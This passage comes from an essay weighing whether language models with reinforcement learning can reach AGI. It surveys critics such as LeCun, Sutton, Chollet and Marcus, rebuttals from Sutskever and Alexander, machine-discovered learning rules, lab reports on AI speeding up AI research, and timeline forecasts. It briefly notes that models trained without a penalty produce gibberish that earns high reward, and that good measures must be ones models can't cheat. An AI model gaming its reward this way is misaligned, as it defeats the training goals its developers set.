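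Children who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the argument. They receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. That much visual data therefore can't be essential, though contact with the physical world still could be, because hearing and touch may give these children what they need.

The calculation is also a weak argument for a new algorithm. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so about half an hour of uploads matches a child's 16,000 hours, and developers can train a transformer on that video. Leading models already learn from images as well as text, some learn from video and sound, and RLVR adds their own attempts at problems. Start-ups building world models (models that predict how a situation will change) can get plenty of video, but not enough of the kind they want. The publication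 Transformer reports that they pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

LeCun's other favourite example, the teenager who learns to drive in a few hours, is about how little practice people need. At 30 miles an hour, the 50 hours that Transformer's writer spent learning come to 1,500 miles, against Waymo's 200 million:

200,000,000 / 1,500 ≈ 133,000

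But a 16-year-old has spent nearly 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and being driven around. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles come to about 6.7 million hours, or roughly 75 times the teenager's waking life. The gap is still large, but most of the factor of 133,000 comes from counting only the last stage of the teenager's training. Neither ratio measures exactly how much experience Waymo's system needed, since its cars drove many of those miles after they were good enough to carry passengers, and the system also trained in simulation.

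Evolution may count as an earlier stage of training. The genome's 775 megabytes are about a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's figure for text, so evolution can't have stored much of what an LLM reads. It could still have shaped the learning rule and what infants pay attention to, such as the face-like patterns newborns prefer to look at. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world. This makes human efficiency less mysterious, but it does little for the case for LLMs, because a good inherited learning rule is what Byrnes thinks they lack.

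### Sutton and Silver: learn from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, objects more to when LLMs learn than to what they learn from. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*), summarized his view as being that LLMs can't learn on the job, so they will need a new architecture however much developers scale them, and that an agent with that architecture will need no special training phase.

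In 2026, Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed, a former student. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's interview with both founders, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls LLMs an amazing breakthrough in the use of language, and estimates that language makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence.

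Sutton's main argument is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. He thinks this also rules out synthetic data as a solution, because a program that generates data can only produce a small and partly wrong world.

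Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is worth making. His example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. An LLM developer would have to hire experts to work out the right training data, while an agent that learned from experience could collect its own. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build and correct the simulators. This is a good objection to the way companies work now, but it becomes weaker if AI can do the engineers' work.

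In a later essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it, and he rejects Sutton's sharp distinction between imitation and experience. The mathematics partly supports him, since pretraining and reinforcement learning both work by making some text more likely. But in pretraining the model never acts, so it never learns from the consequences of its own actions.

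Sutton and Javed are less opposed to human data than their reputation suggests. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton expects future agents to start as copies of experienced ones, so few would learn from scratch.

Sutton's design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". According to *The OaK Architecture* (Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, 2025), every part of it learns continually, and each weight has its own learned step size. The step sizes are meant to keep new learning from overwriting old learning, because most weights would barely change in response to any one example. OaK also creates its own abstractions. A household robot might notice that boiling water is useful and set itself the task of boiling some. It would learn how to do this, then learn what usually follows, and then plan with "boil the kettle" as a single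 step.

Most of this design doesn't exist yet. According to notes by the blogger galtay, Sutton says some parts are waiting for continual deep learning to work, while others have ideas but no specific proposal behind them. Sutton told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old knowledge, is "totally curable". He pointed to step sizes and to continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps adding fresh random units to a network. But his group's published experiments with that algorithm, on fairly small networks, mainly addressed a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Javed doubts that developers could apply these methods to an existing LLM and thinks they would have to train a new one from scratch.

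Sutton also said in the interview that nobody in AI had yet built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he suspected there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, is one. It learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games and planned with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

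David Silver, who was Sutton's student and worked on MuZero, wants to train AI without any human data. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, was worth $5 billion by September 2026 and plans to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as "anti-LLM", though Silver says generative language models will do well without him.

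Silver's best evidence is from Go. The original AlphaGo started by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Human examples were unnecessary and may have done harm. But Go has exact rules and every game has a winner, so a program can quickly play millions of games and get a clear result from each. For the wider world, Silver and Sutton suggested in a 2025 essay that rewards could come from measurements, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. Those signals are slow and easy to misread, and Silver's company, Ineffable, has no product that shows how well they work.

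### Reward from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) apply the lesson of Go to LLMs in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*. They think that training a model to predict text traps it in a local minimum, where it relies on surface patterns and small changes don't help, and that later reinforcement learning can't easily get it out. They presented the paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*.

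Their first evidence comes from programming languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck has eight single-symbol commands for moving along a tape of numbers and changing them. Befunge programs are laid out on a grid and can run in any direction. The researchers gave six models the rules and worked examples, then set them tasks that are easy in Python. In Brainfuck, five of the models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 Coder, and GPT-4o) printed a two-letter word at most 13% of the time and never sorted a list of five items. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with much more reinforcement learning, printed words 64% to 71% of the time and copied text 95% of the time, but sorted only 1% of lists. It had no such advantage in Befunge, where all six models could usually print words when given enough examples, but almost none could write a program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

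The researchers then trained two kinds of agent on a small Go board. One learned by reinforcement alone. The other first imitated games by the top 100 human players, then learned by reinforcement with a penalty for drifting away from what it had imitated. Its objective was to maximise

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the imitator and KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from it. The agent that had never seen human games won 66% of the time when β was 0.1 and 92% when β was 0.5.

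But a stronger penalty made the imitator worse, so the penalty probably caused much of the result. Han and colleagues agree that without it, both agents could eventually reach the same level. They kept it because LLMs trained without one tend to produce gibberish that earns a high reward. This is less of a risk when a program checks the answers, and some later RLVR methods, such as DAPO, drop the penalty.

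They also tested Qwen 1.5B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. It initially answered 89% of new questions correctly. Reinforcement learning raised this to 93%, whereas training on bare answers before reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%. This suggests that training on answers without reasoning can make a model less accurate. But the more successful model had also been pretrained on text, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether text prediction is a bad starting point.

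Starting without text would be very hard, because a model with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10^46 chance of hitting on a particular ten-token answer at random. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the chance is 1 in 10^10. Han and colleagues therefore propose that models learn to reason on artificial tasks with few symbols before moving on to language. They would store facts in a separate memory and give the reasoning network only a short context window, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit. They haven't shown that reasoning learned this way carries over to language, and they acknowledge that it might not.

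Later tests in the obscure languages gave different results. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five newer models on 80 problems in each of five obscure languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but none scored above 11.2% in any of the obscure languages. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave models a workspace where they could run code any number of times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was in both tests, averaged 99.7% across four of the five languages in the second test.

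| Test | What GPT-5.4 could use | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Chopra | The language's rules | 2.5% |
| Sharma and Chopra | The rules and up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Unlimited test runs, but it had to write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Unlimited test runs and any method | 98.8% |

GPT-5.4 got the highest score by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, though nobody had told it to. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the same. On one problem it wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, failed, and then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte program passed every test. Describing this strategy to weaker models hardly helped them. Giving them a library of working Python parts raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64 out of 80, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only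 from 4 to 7.

Han and colleagues were right that these models can't simply carry their skill over to an unfamiliar notation. But their tests don't show that only reward-based pretraining can fix this, because models that began with text prediction worked around the problem once they had tools, as a sensible human programmer would.

### Chollet: search for programs

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks LLMs are good at applying stored patterns but bad at building a new procedure when no stored one fits. His company, Ndea, is working on program search. Given a few examples of a puzzle and its solution, the system looks for a short program that turns each input into the right output, such as "find the largest shape, colour it red and move it to the corner". It can check a candidate by running it, and a short program that fits every example is likely to fit the next one.

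The search is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 100^10, or 10^20, programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 3^10, or 59,049, would remain. Chollet therefore wants neural networks to guide the search, much as a chess player uses intuition to pick a few moves to think about.

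Case and Danger tried search without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program, AlexNot, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. That score is far below those of the leading LLMs, but impressive for 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Combined with a neural solver, AlexNot scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. Case and Danger recommend such combinations over a return to purely symbolic AI.

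*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet softened his view later in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did far better on ARC than earlier models. He called it a breakthrough and guessed that it was searching through chains of thought, which he regarded as programs written in ordinary language. An OpenAI researcher described o3 as an LLM with more reinforcement learning. These descriptions could both be true, in which case LLMs can learn to do program search, and Chollet's complaint becomes one about how efficiently they do it.

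### Cao and Marcus: join networks to symbols

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that an LLM is like a very dense net, and that more data and weights make the mesh finer but always leave some holes. He thinks people form new concepts by continually revising a graph of the ones they have, and that an LLM can't do this because its weights are fixed. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with a symbolic system that can change after deployment.

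Its first demonstration doesn't show that the symbolic part is needed. An engineer asked the system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice like the scales on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor put the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got designs they thought looked similar. Scientists have published papers about such lattices for decades, so neither system had to invent the idea.

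Marcus argues that neural networks lack variables, meaning symbols that can stand for anything, and so don't reliably learn rules that apply to every case. In the 1990s, he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples, which end in 0. Given 1111, such a network tends to answer 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A person sees that the rule is "copy x". Transformers are less prone to this mistake, because attention can copy a token from one place to another whatever the token is.

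Marcus wants hybrids, and some have worked very well. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a language model suggested extra points and lines for a geometry problem, and a symbolic program deduced what followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. But the next year, LLMs from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language.

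GPT-5.4's Brainfuck programs also came from a hybrid system, since a neural network wrote them with the help of Python, a symbolic system with variables. Marcus could fairly cite them as evidence for his view, as he did with GPT-6 Astra's symbolic models of its surroundings. But OpenAI did not have to build a new kind of network to produce them. If an LLM with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic, then developers have already adopted much of Marcus's proposal, and the remaining dispute is whether symbols also need to be inside the network.

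### What other researchers think

Many researchers share the critics' doubts. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities. The survey came out before most of AI's recent successes in mathematics, and its wording is loose enough that someone who regarded RLVR as a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected LLMs to produce AGI.

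The companies that build LLMs are also unsure whether LLMs are enough for AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer. Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, has argued that LLMs can't make the creative leaps of human geniuses and that they should be able to simulate the physical world before they write equations or code, as 杨 reports. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, to look for new architectures.

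## The case that language models with reinforcement learning are enough, or will find what is missing

People who expect LLMs to lead to AGI can accept much of this criticism. They may argue that training on text prediction doesn't limit a model to human-level ability, that reinforcement learning can find procedures nobody has written down, or that LLMs will soon help invent whatever they lack. Someone who rejects the first two arguments can still accept the third.

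### Why prediction need not stop at the human level

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, disputed the common criticism that an LLM can at best equal people because it imitates them. He told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. In a conversation with Jensen Huang, he gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name reliably, a model has to work out who did it.

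Suppose the novel has eight suspects. The model's loss on the murderer's name depends on how it guesses:

At random: −ln(1/8) ≈ 2.08
By ruling out the five most obvious suspects: −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10
By solving the case, with 95% confidence: −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05

When a model predicts the culprit's name in a detective novel, solving the case gives the lowest loss, so training favours it. But a rule of thumb about how such novels usually end achieves almost half of the reduction in loss, and the name is one token in a book of perhaps 100,000. Solving the case instead of using the rule of thumb therefore improves the average loss per token by only about 0.00001. The objective rewards understanding, but sometimes so weakly that training may never produce it.

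Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, took the argument further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Somebody who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose the two primes first and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. A scientist writing up an experiment only has to report what happened, but the model has to predict it. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that a predictor may need to be much more intelligent than the writer. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that human intelligence doesn't set an upper limit on the task, but disputed the comparison with being human. According to one influential theory, brains also learn by predicting their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either.

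A superhuman predictor wouldn't necessarily write superhuman text. Given the first half of an amateur's flawed proof, the best prediction is a flawed second half. To get around this, Sutskever suggested in 2023 asking the model what a person of great insight would do, in the hope that it could extrapolate to how someone who had never existed would act.

An imitator can beat the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games by players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at about 1500 when it chose the moves it gave the highest probability. To see how, suppose each weak player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that learns these odds and always plays the most likely move is right every time. But choosing the most likely move only removes mistakes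 that most players don't share. It can't produce a move that none of them would consider, and a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

Sutskever has since become less confident in scale. In November 2025, he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.

### Searching through chains of thought

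Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what people write because it rewards what works. A model that can multiply single digits, add and copy can do long multiplication if it writes down each intermediate result. If it can also write "let me check this another way", it can catch some of its own mistakes. Steps like these can be combined in far too many ways to try them all, which is also the problem with Chollet's program search. The pretrained model narrows the search because training starts with sequences the model is already likely to produce, reinforces the ones that reach the right answer, and then samples variations on those.

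In 2025, a reader commenting on Byrnes's essay argued that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought could perhaps rediscover the simple core of intelligence, even if that core is too complex for a model to learn as part of predicting a single token. The reader wrote that a long chain of thought can combine the small algorithms a model has learned into more advanced ones, using the text as working memory, and that reinforcement learning can gradually find the best of these for any task that is easy to check. The reader thought this might be enough because evolution produced the human brain by brute force.

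Byrnes replied that a new large-scale learning algorithm can come from either research, in which people run small experiments, puzzle over the results and try again, or blind search. Every such algorithm so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, came from research, though blind search sometimes set a few numerical details. He expects this to continue. If the reader meant that LLMs would do the research themselves, his answer was closer to "maybe".

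The reader accepted that blind search had not succeeded before, but thought this history might be a poor guide. LLMs with reinforcement learning are much better at finding algorithms than any earlier automatic method, and have found ways to solve olympiad mathematics problems. The core of intelligence may also be unusually easy to find, since evolution found it and the result fits in the genome. On this view, blind search might succeed only once before superintelligence, so the lack of earlier successes is weak evidence that it will fail.

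Byrnes and the reader were partly talking about different things. Byrnes meant the learning procedure that developers write, while the reader imagined a learning algorithm appearing inside the trained model, as a way of taking notes and thinking that lets it master new subjects. Reinforcement learning would favour such an algorithm only if the rewards depended on it. The ability to master a new field adds little when a model gets one short problem at a time. It would help much more if the model had to spend a simulated month in an unfamiliar job, but each attempt would take a lot of computation and might produce only one reward.

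The comparison with evolution also needs some arithmetic. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation in evolution's search at about 10^41 operations, by adding up the activity of all nervous systems over roughly a billion years. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25:

10^41 / (2 × 10^25) = 5 × 10^15

Nobody can repeat a search as large as evolution's, so reinforcement learning would have to be vastly more efficient, and it might be. Worms and other small animals did most of evolution's computation as they lived, and reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal. Gradient descent also moves every weight in a useful direction, whereas mutations are random.

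Evolution's success is also weaker evidence than it looks. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that only a planet where evolution produced intelligent beings would have anyone on it to ask how likely that was, so we would observe a success even if it took extraordinary luck. Crows and octopuses evolved problem-solving separately from us, which suggests that some of the steps did not need such luck, but neither does science.

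Byrnes's own estimate of the compute needed to train an AGI makes a search for the right algorithm seem easier. If that algorithm needs only 2 × 10^22 operations to train, 10^26 operations would be enough to train 5,000 candidates in full. That could be plenty for a search that starts with good guesses, though far too few for a blind one.

### Learning rules that machines have found

Computers have already found some learning rules by search, and a few of these are exceptions to Byrnes's history. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to evolve machine learning from almost nothing. Xiangning Chen and colleagues found a rule called Lion, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Silver, presented their method, DiscoRL, in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*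 (Nature, 2025). Two other systems from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, use LLMs to propose changes to a program and keep the versions that score well.

| Project | What the computer searched | What people fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Short programs made of basic mathematical operations, starting from empty ones | The operations, three functions to fill in (set up, predict, learn) and small image-sorting tasks | Rediscovered small neural networks and gradient descent |
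| Lion | Programs that turn gradients into changes in the weights, starting from a standard rule, AdamW | The networks, the way of computing gradients and the tests; people also simplified the winning program | Often matched or beat AdamW on large models, with less memory |
| DiscoRL | The weights of a network that sets learning targets for game-playing agents | The agents' general design, gradient descent and the training games | Beat the leading human-designed rules on Atari games |
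| AlphaEvolve | Computer code for many problems, including part of Gemini's training software | Each problem, a starting program and an automatic score | Cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Code, including a formula that spreads work among the parts of a language model | The rest of the model and its training | A slightly better formula than a standard one |

Lion is the clearest exception. Leaving out a term that shrinks the weights, its rule is

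w ← w − α sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

where w is a weight, α is the step size, g is the current gradient and m is a running average of earlier ones. Every weight moves by the same amount, and only the direction varies. AdamW also tracks how large each weight's gradients usually are, so it has to store an extra number per weight. Chen and colleagues found Lion by making random changes to programs and keeping the better ones, and Google used it in a working advertising system. That is more than setting a few numerical details, but it is still a small change to gradient descent.

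DiscoRL changes more. A person who designs a reinforcement learning algorithm decides what the agent should predict, such as its future score, and how the predictions should change after each experience. Oh and colleagues let a second network decide much of this. If θ stands for the agent's weights and η for the second network's, the agent learns by

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_η(θ)

and the software then adjusts η to increase J(θ′), the reward that the agent gets after learning. Suppose an agent has a single weight that starts at 0, and its reward is −(θ − 3)², so it does best at 3. A rule that moves the weight by η = 1 gives a reward of −4. The slope of the reward with respect to η is 4, so a step of size 0.1 raises η to 1.4. The next agent to start from 0 reaches 1.4 and gets −2.56. The agent hasn't become any better at the start. The rule that teaches it has.

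The rule that DiscoRL found on 57 Atari games also worked well on games not used in the search, and a version developed on 103 environments did better on several new ones. This counts against the idea that a machine can only find a rule that suits the tasks it searched on. But the search followed gradients through a space that the researchers had designed, so it was not blind. The agents all played games, so the result doesn't show that the same method could find a better way to train an LLM, let alone something like the cortex's algorithm.

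AutoML-Zero comes closest to what Byrnes's reader had in mind, since it started with empty programs and found an important learning algorithm. However, people had known that algorithm for decades, and the tasks were tiny. Byrnes is still right that no search has produced a new large-scale replacement for gradient descent.

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve don't fit either of his categories. Their LLMs propose changes with some understanding of the code, as a researcher would, but an automatic score decides which changes survive, as in a blind search. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by making the same calculation run faster, which didn't change what Gemini learned. ShinkaEvolve changed the loss, but only by adding a term to help underused parts of the network. If LLMs find a new paradigm, they will probably do it with some similar mixture of reasoning and search, on a much larger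 scale.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could be close even if LLMs can never become AGI. He asks how far back researchers would have to go to find the common ancestor of LLMs and AGI. LeCun accepts deep learning (networks with many layers), so in his view the field went wrong with LLMs. Alexander dates LLMs to 2017, nine years ago, and modern deep learning to 2010.

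He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In a common version, if a years have passed since the last breakthrough of a certain size, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next is

P(T > x) = a / (a + x)

With a = 9, there is an even chance of waiting more than nine years. The chance of waiting more than three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves the 25% chance of a breakthrough within three years that Alexander gives. For something as big as deep learning, he gives a 25% chance within five years. The same formula also produces some much longer waits:

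| Size of the missing breakthrough | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 25% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptrons (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander uses the left-hand side of the first two rows to warn against complacency, and they are enough to support that warning. But a sceptic could use the right-hand side just as well. The only information about AI in the formula is one date, so the answer depends mostly on which row applies. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a different learning algorithm from any in current use, the third row may be as good a guess as the first.

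Alexander thinks Lindy's law probably predicts too slow a pace, since AI has far more researchers than it used to and AIs will soon join them. But a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, so somebody who doubts LLMs has no strong reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years. If LLMs are supposed to invent that paradigm, they presumably have to become better than human researchers first.

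Alexander also expects any delay to be short. OpenAI, Google and their competitors already have enough computing power to train very large models, so they could scale up a new method much faster than they scaled up the transformer. He thinks they won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs are still improving. If progress stalls, he expects them to try existing proposals, and progress to resume where it left off after a few confusing months. This assumes that one of those proposals works and runs well on chips bought for LLMs. The companies also seem less focused on LLMs alone than he suggests, as OpenAI's hiring of Shazeer shows, although that makes an early breakthrough more likely.

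Hassabis's even odds that one or two big ideas are missing fit into the same calculation. Suppose one transformer-sized idea is missing with probability 0.5, and Lindy's law gives the chance of finding it within four years as 4/13, or about 0.31. Then the chance that no missing idea stands in the way four years from now is

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.31) ≈ 0.65

The number would be lower if researchers had to find two ideas one after the other, and higher if research sped up. It is only as reliable as the two guesses behind it, but it shows why doubts about LLMs are not a strong reason to expect long timelines.

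### Whether AI research is like mathematics

Patel was more sceptical than Alexander until recently, largely because LLMs can't learn on the job. He changed his mind because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By October 2026, an OpenAI model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven maths problems that each carry a $1 million prize. He now thinks AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and that they will lead to superintelligence by 2030.

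The philosopher Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof. LLMs have begun to automate proofs, he says, but there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but replies that LLMs solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. He also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so a conjecture is often valuable mainly for the theory people develop while trying to prove it. AI companies mostly want a method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be even more useful in machine learning than in mathematics.

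His example is the transformer. Several research groups were already using attention before 2017, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have combined the existing pieces two years earlier. If the next big idea is also a combination of ideas already in the literature, LLMs should be good at finding it. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen doubt this. Byrnes expects LLMs to help with the search for a new paradigm, but only as one research tool among others.

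Checking an idea is also harder in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty, but a training method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. For this reason, Chen and colleagues had to test their best programs on progressively larger tasks when developing Lion, to remove those that worked only on small tasks. With 10^26 operations, a company can run ten million experiments of 10^19 operations each, but only ten of 10^25.

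Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures a model can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that good measures already exist. One is a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. Others would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether it can work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. He added that good learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers built the transformer to translate languages, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

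The choice between these measures matters a great deal for finding a new paradigm. Loss on unseen text is precise and takes few resources to measure, but a system like the one LeCun wants might never predict text well, and an early version of Byrnes's algorithm might do badly at everything LLMs are good at. An automated researcher that tried to lower this loss would keep improving LLMs and discard such ideas. The video game test would be fairer, but it would be less precise and take more resources to run.

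Patel also describes a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. The result makes it more plausible that AI could speed up the improvement of LLMs, but it isn't evidence that AI could find a different learning algorithm, because the progress in the study didn't require one.

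Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, raised a related worry with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. (Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which each AI helps to build a better one.) If a transformer with reinforcement learning is far from the best learner that could run on a chip, current models may be unable to invent the method that would get them closer. That possibility counts against the common assumption that once an AI is even slightly better than every human researcher, running a million copies will overcome any other obstacle.

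More copies would help only if they failed for different reasons. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding the idea, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of a million copies found it. But a million copies with the same training and the same blind spot could do no better than one.

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a more ordinary obstacle in the same conversation. People greet each new model as AGI, use it for a month, and then notice what it does badly. Research slows down to the speed of its weakest part. If half of a project's time goes on coding and AI makes that half 100 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

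1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98

Schulman thinks this cycle might continue for longer than people expect. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, thought it possible but unlikely that AI would become extremely good at everything people build a test for while some gap between tests and the real world remained, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

### What the laboratories report

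AI companies have begun to measure how much their models speed up their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

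OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures how uneven the progress has been. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, though OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development.

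These success rates roughly doubled or more than doubled in seven months, which is strong evidence that LLMs will soon do a large share of routine AI research. None of the figures measures whether an agent can think of a new learning algorithm. OpenAI also warned in September that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it with humans still involved.

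Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three months inside the company. Patel quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Google and METR may both be right, since they studied different companies and a lab can finish well-scoped tasks faster without reaching better models much sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. It adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

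The research group Epoch AI has tried to test invention more directly with an evaluation called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

Forecasters disagree about how soon that will change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate all AI research in 2027, and that LLMs' need for so much data will then disappear fairly quickly. He can therefore agree with LLMs' critics about the models' flaws and still expect superintelligence within a few years. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he doubts that better software alone, with the same chips and the same real-world data, can sustain one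 for long enough. His median date for full automation is 2040.

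## What a transformer with a scratchpad can compute

Training can only find algorithms that some setting of the weights can carry out. Theorists have therefore asked what a transformer could compute with ideal weights. The answer depends on whether the transformer can write intermediate text before giving its output.

### One pass through the layers

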